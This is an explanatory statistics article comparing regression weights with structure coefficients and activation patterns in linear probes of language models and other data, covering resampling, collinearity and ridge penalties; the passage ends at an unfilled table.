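# Stability of feature attributions under resampling and collinearity: regression weights versus activation correlations in linear probes

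## Two ways to read a linear model: weights and correlations

A linear probe is a linear model that researchers fit to a neural network's internal activity to test whether that activity contains information about some property of the input or task. A language model turns each word or word fragment into a long list of numbers, called an activation or hidden state, and each layer computes a new list from the previous one. In a mid-sized open model, the list has a few thousand entries. The probe multiplies each entry by a weight, adds up the products and predicts the property from the sum. If the predictions are accurate on examples the probe was not fitted to, a weighted sum is enough to extract the property from the activations.

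Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, collected hidden states from two open models, LLaMA 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B, as they wrote out their reasoning. They copied each state into a second run, in which the model had to answer the same question immediately, and labelled the state by whether that answer was correct. They then trained a linear probe to predict the label from the state alone. Across 25 tasks, the probes' average area under the ROC curve on held-out questions was 0.84 for LLaMA and 0.80 for Qwen, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation.

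A figure like 0.84 doesn't show which of the several thousand entries carry the information, which is often what people want to know. Psychologists had the same question about batteries of test scores, and brain researchers had it later, with more at stake. In *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*, Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013) imagined a surgeon using a map of classifier weights to decide where to cut, and warned that the surgeon could remove the wrong tissue and miss the tissue that should be removed. The mathematics is the same in all these fields, so "feature" will mean any input to the linear model: an activation entry, a neuron, a voxel (one small cube of a brain scan) or a test score.

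People mainly interpret each feature in a fitted linear model by its weight or its correlation with the model's output. The weight is the number the model multiplies the feature by, and the correlation measures how closely the feature and the output rise and fall together.

### The quantities

Write x₁ to xₚ for the features of one example and w₁ to wₚ for the weights. The probe score is the weighted sum:

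s = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₚxₚ

Most probes also add a constant, which shifts every score equally and can be ignored here. A classifier like Mehrafarin and Konstas's then uses an S-shaped function to turn the score into a probability. The probe has one weight for each entry in the activation, so the weights also define a direction in activation space. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) treats the score as the projection of an activation onto this direction.

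The weight wⱼ is the amount by which the score rises when feature j rises by one unit and every other feature stays where it is. It depends on the unit: a feature in millimetres gets a thousandth of the weight that it would get in metres. Standardized weights remove this by putting every feature on the scale of its own standard deviation (SD):

standardized weight of feature j = wⱼ × SD(xⱼ)

Mehrafarin and Konstas standardized the hidden states before fitting, so their weights are already of this kind.

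The structure coefficient is the ordinary correlation between a feature and the score:

corr(xⱼ, s) = Cov(xⱼ, s) / (SD(xⱼ) × SD(s))

Its unscaled relative is the activation pattern. Let Cov(x) stand for the square table that holds the covariance of every feature with every other. Then

a = Cov(x)w, or for a single feature, aⱼ = Cov(xⱼ, x₁)w₁ + … + Cov(xⱼ, xₚ)wₚ = Cov(xⱼ, s)

In the long form, a feature's entry in the pattern is its own weight times its variance, plus the weight of each other feature times the covariance between the two. Dividing aⱼ by the standard deviations of the feature and the score gives the structure coefficient. Some researchers divide by the variance of the score instead, as *Frame-invariant topological representations of trabecular bone microarchitecture for strength prediction* (2025) does in a study of bone scans. Each entry is then the slope of a regression of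 that feature on the score. This division changes the length of the pattern but not its direction.

The class-mean difference is the average activation of one class minus the average activation of the other, so it can be computed without fitting a model. It can still serve as a probe. *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* (2026) projects activations onto it, puts the decision boundary halfway between the two projected class means, and compares the resulting probe with a logistic probe at the same layer.

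### A large weight on a feature without signal

Weights and correlations can disagree even with only two features. Let x₁ be a signal plus noise, and let x₂ be the same noise alone. The signal is +1 for one class and −1 for the other, and the classes are equally common. The noise is independent of the signal and also has variance 1. Subtracting x₂ from x₁ removes the noise, so the best weights are (1, −1) and the score equals the signal.

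| Reading | x₁ = signal + noise | x₂ = the same noise |
|---|---|---|
| Weight | 1 | −1 |
| Standardized weight | 1.41 | −1 |
| Structure coefficient | 0.71 | 0 |
| Activation pattern | 1 | 0 |
| Class-mean difference | 2 | 0 |

The 0.71 is 1/√2 because half the variance of x₁ is signal. Statisticians call x₂ a suppressor, a feature that is unrelated to the target but improves the prediction by cancelling noise in another feature. In Haufe and colleagues' version, the noise is a heartbeat that drowns out the brain signal in one channel and appears alone in a second channel. *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (Gjølbye, Haufe and Hansen, 2025) describes a model that predicts epilepsy from seizure activity in one brain region and uses a healthy region as a measure of the noise. A map of the weights would highlight both regions.

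Correlations can also mislead, because a feature that the model doesn't use can still have the highest correlation with its output. Suppose we add a third feature, x₃, equal to the signal plus noise with variance 0.1. Since x₁ − x₂ already equals the signal, a least-squares fit gives x₃ a weight of zero, but its structure coefficient is 0.95, the highest of the three.

The structure coefficient and the activation pattern can also differ. If the noise in x₁ and x₂ grows to nine times the variance of the signal, the structure coefficient of x₁ drops from 0.71 to 0.32 while its pattern entry stays at 1. Haufe and colleagues generally prefer the covariance because the strength of the signal in a channel does not depend on how noisy the channel is. They acknowledge that correlation can be preferable when a high-variance artefact has a weak, accidental link to the target, since such an artefact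 can dominate a covariance map.

Their second example shows why units matter when comparing weights. Two classes have means of 1.5 and −1.5 on the first feature and identical means on the second, and within each class the two features correlate at −0.77. The best linear classifier has weights proportional to (1, 2), so the feature without any class difference gets twice the weight. Much of this difference comes from scale, because the second feature varies far less than the first. Multiplying each weight by its feature's overall standard deviation gives about 1.8 and 0.8. The second feature still has a substantial weight, as expected of a suppressor, but the first now has the larger one.

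### Filters and patterns

Haufe and colleagues explain the disagreement by distinguishing backward models from forward models. A backward model, such as a linear probe, estimates the quantity of interest from the data, s = wᵀx. A forward model goes from the quantity to the data, x = as + noise, and describes how strongly each feature expresses the quantity. They call the weights of a backward model "extraction filters" and the coefficients of a forward model "activation patterns". A filter has to amplify the signal and suppress everything else. Each weight mixes both effects, so neither its size nor its sign shows whether the feature carries the signal.

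They also proved that every linear backward model has exactly one matching forward model, provided that the leftover noise is uncorrelated with the scores. For several scores at once, with the weights in the columns of a matrix W, the patterns are

A = Cov(x) W Cov(s)⁻¹

With one score, the last factor is division by the variance of the score, and the formula reduces to the activation pattern defined above. Filters and patterns point in the same direction when the features are uncorrelated and have equal variances, conditions that real recordings rarely meet.

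In a simulation with 64 channels, Haufe and colleagues mixed a weak signal with a much stronger distractor and background noise. The weights of logistic classifiers correlated with the signal's true pattern at 0.44 without a penalty, 0.65 with a penalty that pushes most weights to zero, and 0.76 with a penalty on squared weights. The patterns computed from these weights correlated with it at 0.96 to 0.99. However, the data came from a linear forward model, so the simulation met the method's assumptions by design. Haufe and colleagues also caution that any probe's pattern is only as good as its score, so when a weak probe leaves noise in the score, the noisy features also appear in the pattern.

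### Function and structure coefficients

Psychology has older names for the same two readings. Discriminant analysis finds the weighted sum of variables that best separates two or more groups, and canonical correlation analysis finds a weighted sum in each of two sets of variables so that the two sums correlate as highly as possible. In both methods, the weighted sum is called a function, its weights are function coefficients (usually standardized), and the correlations between the variables and the function are structure coefficients. Finch and Laking (2008), in *Evaluation of the Use of Standardized Weights for Interpreting Results*, compare structure coefficients to the loadings in factor analysis, which psychologists use to decide what a hidden factor stands for.

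In discriminant analysis, the structure coefficient has a total version and a within-group version, and published tables do not always make clear which one they contain. The total version correlates the feature with the score across all examples, so it includes the difference between groups. The within-group version correlates them after subtracting each group's mean, so it measures only how they vary together within groups. In Haufe and colleagues' second example, the first feature has a total structure coefficient of 0.90 and a within-group one of 0.64 for the same data and weights, while the second feature has zero for both. Schneider (2006) noted in *Application of a Structure Coefficient Rule of Thumb* that the statistics package SAS printed both versions, while SPSS printed only the within-group one. SAS's *The CANDISC Procedure* also lists a between-class version, which correlates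 the class means. This version is useless with two classes because two points always lie on a straight line, so the correlation is 1 or −1 whenever it exists.

Psychologists and statisticians never agreed on which coefficient to interpret, a dispute that Finch and Laking recount. Rencher held that a standardized weight reflects what a variable contributes in the presence of the others, and that structure coefficients are "useless in gauging the importance of a given variable" in that sense. His reason was that, with two groups, the structure coefficients are proportional to the t statistics from comparing the groups on each variable separately. Huberty and Olejnik saw little use in ranking variables by importance. They wanted to know what the function measures, so they looked at the variables that correlate with it most.

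Haufe and colleagues derived nearly the same algebra as Rencher but viewed the result more favorably. A least-squares fit to a target y has the weights w = Cov(x)⁻¹Cov(x, y). Multiplying w by Cov(x) to get the pattern removes the inverse and leaves Cov(x, y), the covariance of each feature separately with the target. With two classes, this is the difference between the class means, up to a constant. Rencher concluded that this step loses the multivariate information. Haufe and colleagues intended it to remove the noise cancellation built into the weights, although they grant that the pattern then supports no more than a feature-by-feature analysis would.

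Rencher's objection is sound when we want to know how the model combines its features, but it is weaker for finding which features contain the signal.

The cancellation is exact only for least squares without a penalty, which includes linear discriminant analysis. Most probes of language models use a logistic loss and a penalty, so their activation patterns only approximate the class-mean difference. Gjølbye and colleagues argue for keeping the score in the formula anyway, because replacing it with the true label would explain the task instead of the model. For a model that predicts age from brain connectivity, *Network-level enrichment provides a framework for biological interpretation of machine learning results* similarly distinguishes a connection's covariance with predicted age from its correlation with actual age.

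A weight describes how the model uses a feature, given all the others. A structure coefficient or an activation pattern describes how the feature varies with the model's output. Neither is a causal claim about the network. The bone-scan study states that its pattern describes covariance with a prediction, not a causal effect, and a probe's weights describe only the probe, which the researcher fitted after the network was trained.

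In language models, the two readings can give very different directions. *How Language Models Choose Sides* (2026), a study of how models represent the ranking of conflicting instructions, computed three directions for the same distinction: the class-mean difference, the same difference corrected for the covariance within classes (which is the weight vector of discriminant analysis), and the weights of a logistic probe. The cosine between two directions is 1 if they coincide and 0 if they are at right angles. The mean difference had an average absolute cosine of 0.02 with the corrected version and 0.07 with the logistic weights. Between the two sets of weights, the average was only 0.30. Mehrafarin and Konstas likewise found that their probes' weights did not point along the difference between the classes, and built their interventions from class means instead.

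### The same reading on another sample

All these numbers are computed from a finite sample, and another sample would have given somewhat different ones. Sampling error is the difference between a coefficient computed from the sample and its value in the whole population. Collinearity is correlation among features so strong that the others nearly predict one of them, and it increases the sampling error of the weights. If two features are nearly identical, the weights (1, 0), (0.5, 0.5) and (3, −2) produce almost the same score, and chance variation in the sample can determine which of them the fit returns. A structure coefficient also has sampling error, because it is computed from the same sample using the score those weights produce, and it is not obvious how much of the weights' sampling error it avoids.

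In *Invariance on Multivariate Results*, Thompson asked whether function and structure coefficients in canonical analysis differ in their sensitivity to sampling error. The same question applies directly to probes. If a researcher keeps the network fixed, draws a fresh set of examples and fits the probe again, which would change less, the weights or the correlations?

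## How stability is measured

Most researchers can't keep drawing new samples, so they refit the probe on different selections of examples from the one they have.

### Bootstrap, jackknife, split halves and folds

Bradley Efron introduced the bootstrap in *Bootstrap Methods* (1979), where one of his examples was the error rate of a linear discriminant analysis. For a probe with n labelled examples, it works like this:

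1. Draw n examples at random, putting each one back before drawing the next. Some examples come up several times, and about 37% never do.
2. Fit the probe to the drawn examples and calculate its weights and structure coefficients.
3. Repeat both steps, typically 1,000 times or more.

The standard deviation of a coefficient over these refits estimates its standard error. Cutting off the lowest and highest 2.5% of the values leaves a 95% percentile interval.

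The jackknife leaves out one example at a time, so n examples give n refits. If bᵢ is the coefficient without example i and b̄ is the average of these values, then

standard error = √[ (n − 1)/n × Σ(bᵢ − b̄)² ]

Dividing the sum of squared deviations by n − 1, as in the usual variance formula, would give far too small a value here because the refits share nearly all their examples. Efron showed that the jackknife is a linear approximation to the bootstrap. The jackknife works better for quantities that change smoothly, like a correlation, than for a feature's rank, which stays the same until two features swap places.

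In the split-half method, the researcher randomly divides the sample in two, fits a probe to each half and compares the two probes, usually over many random splits. The halves share no examples, so noise from shared examples cannot inflate the agreement between the probes. But each probe is fit to only half the data, so its coefficients are noisier than those of a probe fit to the full sample.

In five-fold cross-validation, the researcher divides the sample into five parts and fits the probe five times, each time leaving out a different part on which to measure accuracy. This also produces five sets of weights, which the researcher can compare without any further fitting.

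None of these procedures captures variation from a step the researcher doesn't repeat, such as choosing the layer or the penalty strength. Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, trained probes to detect harmful requests in four base models, then applied them to models derived from these. Tsatsos chose the layer anew in each of eight folds, and for Llama-3.1-8B the choice ranged from layer 12 to 23. Choosing anew is sensible for measuring accuracy, but weights from different layers multiply different features, so comparing weights across refits requires one fixed layer. The result then omits the uncertainty about which layer to use.

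A bootstrap can also resample the test data without refitting the probe. Tsatsos did this with a separate test set, resampling its 2,474 prompts 1,000 times. The resulting intervals describe the uncertainty in each probe's accuracy, but the weights could still change a great deal with new training data.

Structure coefficients also require choosing the examples on which to correlate each feature with the probe's score. Using each resample lets both the weights and the correlations among features vary, while using the same reference set for every refitted probe lets only the weights vary. The two methods can give different standard errors, so a study should report which one it used.

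### Examples from the same text or person

Resampling single examples assumes that they are independent, and activations from the same text are not. Hundreds of words from one document share a topic, an author and a style. For a simple average, this multiplies the variance by

1 + (m − 1)ρ

where m is the number of examples per text and ρ is the correlation between examples from the same text. With 100 texts, 100 examples from each and ρ = 0.1, the factor is 10.9. The 10,000 examples then carry about as much information as 917 independent ones, and a bootstrap over single examples gives a standard error 3.3 times too small.

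Resampling should draw whole texts, or whole people in a study with repeated measurements, and keep all the examples from each one together. Split halves and folds should also keep these examples together. Otherwise, examples from one text can end up in both fits and make them agree more than fits on new texts would.

*Bootstrap confidence intervals in multi-level simultaneous component analysis* states that, for data with several levels, the resampling scheme depends on which levels are random and which are fixed. If a finding should hold for new people, people are random and the researcher has to resample them. If a study concerns only five particular languages, the languages are fixed and the researcher resamples within each. Treating more than one level as random greatly increases the number of observations needed.

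Tsatsos grouped prompts that share alarming words, such as a question about killing a computer process and one about killing a person, and left out one group at a time. This reduces 450 prompts to eight groups. Any two training sets share six of their seven groups, so Tsatsos warns that the confidence intervals over folds are too narrow, and one dataset isn't enough to estimate by how much.

### Testing structure coefficients

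Sajobi, Fick and Lix compare several tests for the weights of a discriminant function, which use approximate, empirical and exact distributions. Structure coefficients had no formula for their standard error when Dalgleish (1994), in *Discriminant Analysis*, proposed estimating it with the bootstrap and the jackknife.

Many researchers relied on a cut-off, interpreting any variable with a structure coefficient above about 0.3. Finch and Laking explain one version, 0.32, by noting that its square is roughly 0.1, so a variable at the cut-off shares about 10% of its variance with the function. The cut-off is the same for 30 examples as for 3,000. Factor analysts had a similar rule for loadings. Zhang, Preacher and Luo (2010) report that Cudeck and O'Dell criticized that rule as inflexible and recommended standard errors or confidence intervals.

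Dalgleish argued that a structure coefficient should at least differ significantly from zero before anyone interprets it. On his example data set, the bootstrap and jackknife led to different interpretations than the usual cut-offs did. With a cut-off of 0.3, a coefficient of 0.35 with a standard error of 0.25 would be interpreted, although it could easily be zero in the population. A coefficient of 0.20 with a standard error of 0.05 would be ignored, although it is four standard errors from zero.

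Dalgleish then used simulated data to check how often each method wrongly flagged a variable and how often its intervals contained the true value. The results favored the percentile interval and the standard bootstrap test, which normally divides the coefficient by its bootstrap standard error. According to Finch and Laking, the bootstrap intervals had a false positive rate somewhat below the intended 5%, but closer to it than the rates for cut-offs of 0.3, 0.4 and 0.5. They also report Finch's 2007 simulation, in which every method, including the bootstrap interval, flagged too many variables.

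The method spread slowly. *A SAS Macro for Bootstrapping the Results of Discriminant Analyses* (1995) provided a ready-made program, but in 2006 Schneider still described significance tests for structure coefficients as not readily available.

A structure coefficient can pass a significance test without being stable. With enough data, coefficients of 0.50 and 0.52 will both differ significantly from zero while their order still changes from sample to sample.

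### Scores of agreement

The standard error describes one coefficient at a time, in that coefficient's own units. A standard error of 0.1 therefore means different things for a weight, which has no upper limit, and for a correlation, which can't exceed 1. Standard errors also don't show how coefficients vary together. If two features are nearly identical, both weights can have large standard errors while their sum barely changes across resamples.

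The sign-flip rate is the share of refits in which a coefficient has the opposite sign from the full fit. If the refitted coefficients are normally distributed around the full-fit value, a coefficient two standard errors from zero flips in about 2% of refits, and one very close to zero flips in about half. In a probe with thousands of small weights, a high average rate may come almost entirely from features that hardly affect the score.

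Rank correlation compares how two refits order the features, often by the absolute size of their attributions. It ignores how much the attributions differ in size, so a long tail of unimportant features can dominate it. If two refits of a probe with 4,000 features agree perfectly on the order of the top 20 and order the rest at random, their rank correlation is only about 0.015.

The intraclass correlation, which brain-imaging studies often report, is the share of the variance in the coefficients that comes from differences between features instead of differences between refits. With the same variance between refits, it is higher when the features differ more. If the variance between refits is 1, the intraclass correlation is 0.9 when the variance between features is 9, and 0.5 when that variance is 1. Collinear features often have similar structure coefficients, so their intraclass correlation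 can be low even when each coefficient hardly changes between refits.

The cosine between two vectors ignores their lengths, so a weight vector and its double have a cosine of 1. It can also stay close to 1 when the order of the features reverses completely. Suppose three features have structure coefficients of 0.80, 0.85 and 0.90 in one refit, and 0.90, 0.85 and 0.80 in the next. The cosine is 0.995, but the rank correlation is −1. These coefficients are stable enough to show roughly how strongly each feature correlates with the score, but not which feature comes first.

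The cosine between two probes' weights can also be low when the probes agree. If two features are nearly identical, the weights (0.5, 0.5) and (3, −2) are interchangeable, but their cosine is only 0.20. Correlating the two probes' scores on the same examples reveals the agreement and is useful alongside any comparison of weights, though it can't show which set of weights to interpret.

### Units and coordinate systems

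Cosine similarity also depends on the units of the features. Suppose three activation dimensions have standard deviations of 100, 1 and 1, and two samples give class-mean differences of (50, 0.5, 0) and (50, 0, 0.5). Their cosine is 0.9999, because the first dimension accounts for almost all of each vector's length. Dividing each dimension by its standard deviation changes the vectors to (0.5, 0.5, 0) and (0.5, 0, 0.5), which have a cosine of 0.5.

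Dimensions with large variance can also make agreement look worse. The differences (10, 0.5, 0.5) and (−10, 0.5, 0.5) have a cosine of −0.99 in raw units and 0.96 after scaling. The raw cosine is negative because the first dimension changed sign, even though it moved by only a fifth of its standard deviation.

Language models have a few dimensions with very large values. Tsatsos compared the class-mean difference in each base model with that in its distilled version, which had been trained further on a stronger model's outputs. For Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the cosine averaged 0.82 in scaled units and varied little between folds. In raw units it ranged from 0.63 to 0.99, which Tsatsos attributes to the large dimensions. Layer choice may also have contributed, since seven folds used layers 17 to 19 and one used layer 27. For Qwen2.5-32B, the cosine averaged 0.86 in scaled units and 0.98 in raw units,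 so using raw units would understate a rotation of about 31 degrees as about 13 degrees.

Converting to raw units divides a standardized weight by the feature's standard deviation but multiplies a standardized pattern entry by it. High-variance dimensions therefore dominate a cosine between raw activation patterns, while low-variance dimensions have more influence on a cosine between raw weights. Comparing these two cosines would confound the choice between weights and patterns with differences in each dimension's influence. Standardized weights and structure coefficients avoid this problem.

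Both refits also need to scale the features by the same standard deviations. If each uses those of its own sample, the two vectors are in slightly different coordinate systems. Tsatsos found that this mattered little for the class-mean difference, changing the cosine by at most 0.025 at any layer.

Even in suitable units, a cosine between two models is hard to interpret without knowing how much refits on one model differ. Tsatsos did not measure this for the probe weights. Their raw cosines between base and distilled models averaged 0.67 to 0.77, which Tsatsos treats as lower bounds on agreement. For the class-mean difference, correcting for sampling noise with 200 random half-splits changed no cosine by more than 0.03, so sampling noise explains little of its rotation.

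### Correcting for overlapping training sets

Refits that share examples also share noise, which raises their agreement. The size of this effect is easy to derive for a linear estimate, one that averages a contribution from each example, as the class-mean difference does within each class. Let μ be the true vector and v the expected squared length of the noise in an estimate. If two training sets of equal size share a fraction s of their examples, then

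expected squared length of each estimate = |μ|² + v
expected dot product of the two estimates = |μ|² + sv

The factor s appears because only the shared examples contribute the same noise to both. Now let q be the share of the squared length that is signal, |μ|² / (|μ|² + v). Dividing the second line by the first gives

expected cosine ≈ q + s(1 − q)

With no signal, q is 0 and the cosine is about s. In five-fold cross-validation, each training set contains 80% of the data and any two share 60% of the data, so s is 60/80, or 0.75. With K folds, s is (K − 2)/(K − 1).

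| Two refits | Expected cosine of pure noise |
|---|---|
| Split halves | 0 |
| Two bootstrap samples | 0.50 |
| Five folds | 0.75 |
| Eight folds | 0.86 |
| Ten folds | 0.89 |
| Jackknife with 450 examples | 0.998 |

The bootstrap value is 0.50 because drawing some examples more than once doubles the noise variance, and the two refits share half of that noise.

Solving for q gives (cosine − s) / (1 − s). A cosine of 0.95 between five-fold refits therefore gives q = 0.80, which is also the cosine to expect between fits to two separate samples of the same size. Split halves instead need a correction for their smaller size. If their cosine is c, fits to two separate samples as large as the whole dataset should have a cosine of about 2c/(1 + c), so a split-half cosine of 0.67 becomes 0.80.

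The overlap formula assumes that the noise spreads over many dimensions. If one dimension dominates, the cosine is always close to 1 or −1, and for pure noise in five-fold refits it averages 0.54 instead of 0.75. Least-squares and logistic weights are also not simple averages over examples, and with few examples per feature, the effect of overlap on them may differ considerably from s.

A shuffled-label baseline avoids these assumptions. The researcher randomly reassigns the labels across the whole sample, repeats the same refits and agreement calculations, then does this again with new shuffles to see how much the scores vary. Within one shuffle, each example has to keep its label in every refit, because reshuffling between refits would remove the shared noise and lower the baseline to about zero. If labels belong to whole texts or people, the researcher should shuffle them at that level.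 Tsatsos's 38 control directions serve a different purpose, because they come from real properties of the prompts, such as length, which can themselves be stable.

Weights and structure coefficients need separate baselines. When all the features share one strong factor, even a score fitted to shuffled labels tends to correlate with all of them in the same direction. Structure coefficients from separate halves of the data can then have a cosine near 1 or −1 by chance, while the cosine between the corresponding least-squares weights is usually much closer to zero.

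## Theory: what sampling error and collinearity do to each coefficient

Least squares chooses the weights that minimize the sum of squared prediction errors. For a least-squares probe, simple algebraic formulas give how much each coefficient varies from sample to sample. The logistic loss has no equally simple formulas, but least squares with a two-class label gives the same direction as discriminant analysis, so the results below are a reasonable first guide to other probes.

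### Variance inflation

Suppose the target y is a weighted sum of the features plus noise with variance σ². Least squares fits all the weights at once, but two simpler regressions give the same weight for feature j:

1. Predict xⱼ from all the other features and keep the leftover, the part of xⱼ that they can't predict.
2. Predict y from this leftover alone. The slope is wⱼ.

Let Rⱼ² be the share of the variance of xⱼ that the other features predict in the first step. The leftover then has variance Var(xⱼ) × (1 − Rⱼ²). In a regression on a single variable, the sampling variance of the slope is σ² divided by n times the variance of that variable, so

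Var(wⱼ) = σ² / (n × Var(xⱼ)) × 1 / (1 − Rⱼ²)

The first factor is the variance the weight would have if feature j were uncorrelated with the others. The second, the variance inflation factor, is 2 when the other features predict half the variance of xⱼ, 10 when they predict 90%, and 100 when they predict 99%. The standard error is multiplied by the square root of this factor.

If the other features predict xⱼ perfectly, the leftover is zero and the weight has no unique value. Sundberg (2002) points out in *Continuum Regression* that this is unavoidable when there are more features than examples. Sundberg illustrates near-perfect collinearity with a classic data set on the heat that cement gives off as it hardens. It has 13 samples, and its four features are ingredient percentages that add up to nearly 100. The least-squares weights are large, but none differs significantly from zero.

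Such a model can still predict well. Averaged over the examples in the sample, errors in the weights add a variance of pσ²/n to the score, where p is the number of features. This variance doesn't depend on the correlations among the features. Collinearity makes it hard to tell which features should get the weight, but it doesn't make the score less accurate on examples like those in the sample.

A correlation between one feature and the target has no inflation factor. If both are normally distributed and their true correlation is ρ, then

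standard error of r ≈ (1 − ρ²) / √n

The standard error of the correlation depends only on the number of examples and the correlation itself. Adding a thousand near-copies of the feature to the data would leave it unchanged but would greatly increase the standard error of the feature's weight.

### Two features that correlate at 0.95

Take two standardized features that correlate at 0.95, each with a true weight of 0.3, a standardized target and 100 examples. Together the features explain 0.3² + 0.3² + 2 × 0.95 × 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.351 of the target's variance, so σ² is 0.649. Each feature predicts 0.95² = 0.9025 of the other's variance, which makes the inflation factor 10.3. Then

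standard error of each weight = √(0.649 / 100 × 10.3) ≈ 0.26

A weight of 0.3 is therefore only 1.16 standard errors from zero, and with normally distributed errors its estimate has the wrong sign in 12% of samples. If the features were uncorrelated and the noise the same, the standard error would be 0.08. Getting it that low despite the collinearity would take about 1,000 examples.

Each feature's correlation with the target is 0.3 + 0.95 × 0.3 = 0.585, with a standard error of about 0.07, so it is almost nine standard errors from zero.

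The data do determine one thing about the weights very well, which is their sum:

Var(w₁ + w₂) = 2σ² / (n(1 + r₁₂)), a standard error of 0.08
Var(w₁ − w₂) = 2σ² / (n(1 − r₁₂)), a standard error of 0.51

Here r₁₂ is the correlation between the features. The true sum of the two weights is 0.6, more than seven standard errors from zero, so they are practically never both negative. But one of them is negative in about one sample in four.

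The difference between the two weights is so uncertain because the two features rarely differ much. Their difference x₁ − x₂ has a variance of only 0.1, compared with 3.9 for their sum. Removing one feature would lower the explained share of the variance only from 0.351 to 0.342, so weights of (0.6, 0) or (0, 0.6) fit nearly as well as an even split.

This uncertainty can affect predictions if the probe is used on different data. The standard error of the score is 0.08 for an example where both features equal 1, but 0.51 for one where x₁ is 1 and x₂ is −1. A probe fitted to texts in which two features always occur together may give quite arbitrary scores on texts in which they don't.

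### Why structure coefficients avoid the inflation

In least squares without a penalty, the inverse in the weights cancels when they are turned into a pattern, so each feature has the same covariance with the score as with the target:

Cov(xⱼ, s) = Cov(xⱼ, y)

To turn this into a correlation, we need the standard deviation of the score, which is R × SD(y). R is the multiple correlation, the correlation between the score and the target, and no other weighted sum of the features has a higher one in the sample. Therefore

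structure coefficient of feature j = corr(xⱼ, y) / R

In the example, R is 0.592 and both structure coefficients are 0.585 / 0.592 = 0.987. Since R is the same for every feature, dividing by it doesn't change the order of the features, their signs or the cosine between two sets of coefficients.

In discriminant analysis with two classes, the weights are w = S⁻¹d, where S is the covariance of the features within classes and d is the class-mean difference. The same cancellation makes the pattern within classes exactly d:

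Sw = SS⁻¹d = d

With the total covariance, the result is a multiple of d.

The inverse is where collinearity does its damage, because S⁻¹ has very large entries when some combination of features hardly varies. The class-mean difference needs only averages, and the standard error of its entry for feature j is

SD(xⱼ within classes) × √(1/n₁ + 1/n₂)

where n₁ and n₂ are the class sizes. Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, illustrate the same contrast for the true directions, without sampling error. As the noise within classes becomes more correlated, the best weights rotate away from the class-mean difference, which itself stays where it is.

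Two conditions limit this advantage. First, the inverse cancels only when the pattern and the weights come from the same examples. If a researcher computes the structure coefficients of every refitted probe on one large reference set, the errors in the weights no longer cancel completely. For normally distributed features, the noise in a pattern entry then has a variance of about σ²Var(xⱼ) / (n − p). This still has no collinearity factor, but the denominator is n − p instead of n, which roughly doubles the noise variance with 8,000 examples and 4,096 features.

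The other condition is that the probe has to predict the target. It does in the two-feature example, where the structure coefficients have a standard error of only about 0.02 and both are above 0.91 in 95% of samples. If the target were unrelated to both features, their correlations with it would stay near zero, with a standard error of 0.1, but R would also be near zero. Each structure coefficient would then be the ratio of two small random numbers, which can vary widely. In half of all samples, the first would be above 0.71 or below −0.71, and the second would usually be close to it. Structure coefficients therefore need their own shuffled-label baseline.

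### Stable values, unstable order

It is tempting to conclude that correlations also give a more reliable ranking of features. With two features, they don't. For standardized features and a standardized target, the least-squares weights satisfy

r₁ = w₁ + r₁₂w₂
r₂ = r₁₂w₁ + w₂

where r₁ and r₂ are the correlations of the features with the target. Subtracting the second line from the first gives

r₁ − r₂ = (1 − r₁₂)(w₁ − w₂)

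The factor 1 − r₁₂ is positive unless the features are identical, so the feature with the higher weight also has the higher correlation. This is true in every sample, because the two equations hold for the sample values themselves. Adding the lines gives r₁ + r₂ = (1 + r₁₂)(w₁ + w₂), and multiplying the two results gives

r₁² − r₂² = (1 − r₁₂²)(w₁² − w₂²)

The order by absolute size is therefore also the same. Structure coefficients share it, since they are the correlations divided by R.

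If the true weights are 0.4 and 0.2 instead of 0.3 each, the true correlations are 0.59 and 0.58. The difference between the weights is 0.2 with a standard error of 0.51, and the difference between the correlations is 0.01 with a standard error of 0.025. Both differences are about 0.4 standard errors, so the feature with the larger true weight ranks first in only 65% of samples by either measure. The correlations vary little between samples, but they are so close together that a small change can reverse their order.

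With three or more features, the other features add terms to the identity:

r₁ − r₂ = (1 − r₁₂)(w₁ − w₂) + (r₁₃ − r₂₃)w₃ + …

The extra terms vanish when features 1 and 2 correlate equally with each of the others. Otherwise, weights and correlations can rank features differently, and one ranking can be more stable than the other. Suppose a third feature, uncorrelated with the original two, has a true weight of 0.4. It then has the largest weight (0.4, against 0.3 for each of the other two) but the smallest correlation (0.4, against 0.585). In samples of 100, the third feature has a larger weight than the first about two-thirds of the time, while the first has a larger correlation than the third about 95% of the time.

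Correlations can thus give a stable order between groups of collinear features, but they can't reliably order the features within a group. In this example, the more stable order is the reverse of the order by weight, so it isn't a better estimate of that order.

Collinearity also makes the errors in the correlations move together. Suppose 1,000 features are unrelated to the target but correlate with each other at 0.5. In samples of 100, each feature's correlation with the target has a standard error of 0.1. If the features were independent, these errors would mostly cancel, and the average of the 1,000 correlations would have a standard error of 0.003. Because the features are correlated, it is 0.07. A single sample can therefore shift the whole set of correlations up or down, and adding more features doesn't reduce that shift.

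### The ridge penalty

Researchers usually penalize large weights. The ridge penalty adds λ times the sum of the squared weights to the sum of squared errors, so a larger λ means smaller weights. Its effect is easiest to see in principal components, which are new axes for the same data. The first axis points in the direction in which the data vary most, and each later axis points in the direction of greatest variance at right angles to the earlier ones. The examples' coordinates along different components are uncorrelated.

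As Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026), in *Pretty Linear Liars*, show, this splits the fit into separate problems with one weight each. Let z be the coordinate along one component, with z and y both centred on zero. Ridge regression then minimizes

Σ(wz − y)² + λw²

Setting the derivative to zero gives w = Σzy / (Σz² + λ). Dividing the top and bottom by n gives

weight = Cov(z, y) / (Var(z) + λ/n)

With λ = 0, this is least squares. If the component is unrelated to the target, their sample covariance still typically has a size of SD(z) × SD(y) / √n. Dividing this by Var(z) gives a weight of about SD(y) / (SD(z) × √n), so sampling error alone produces larger weights for components with smaller SD(z).

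In the two-feature example, the components are the sum and the difference of the features, scaled to unit length. Their variances are 1.95 and 0.05, which is why the difference between the weights is so much noisier than their sum. A ridge penalty adds λ/n to both variances. An addition of 0.2 hardly matters to 1.95, but it makes 0.05 five times as large. With 100 examples and true weights of 0.3, the results are:

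| Penalty λ | Average of each weight | Standard error | Wrong sign |
|---|---|---|---|
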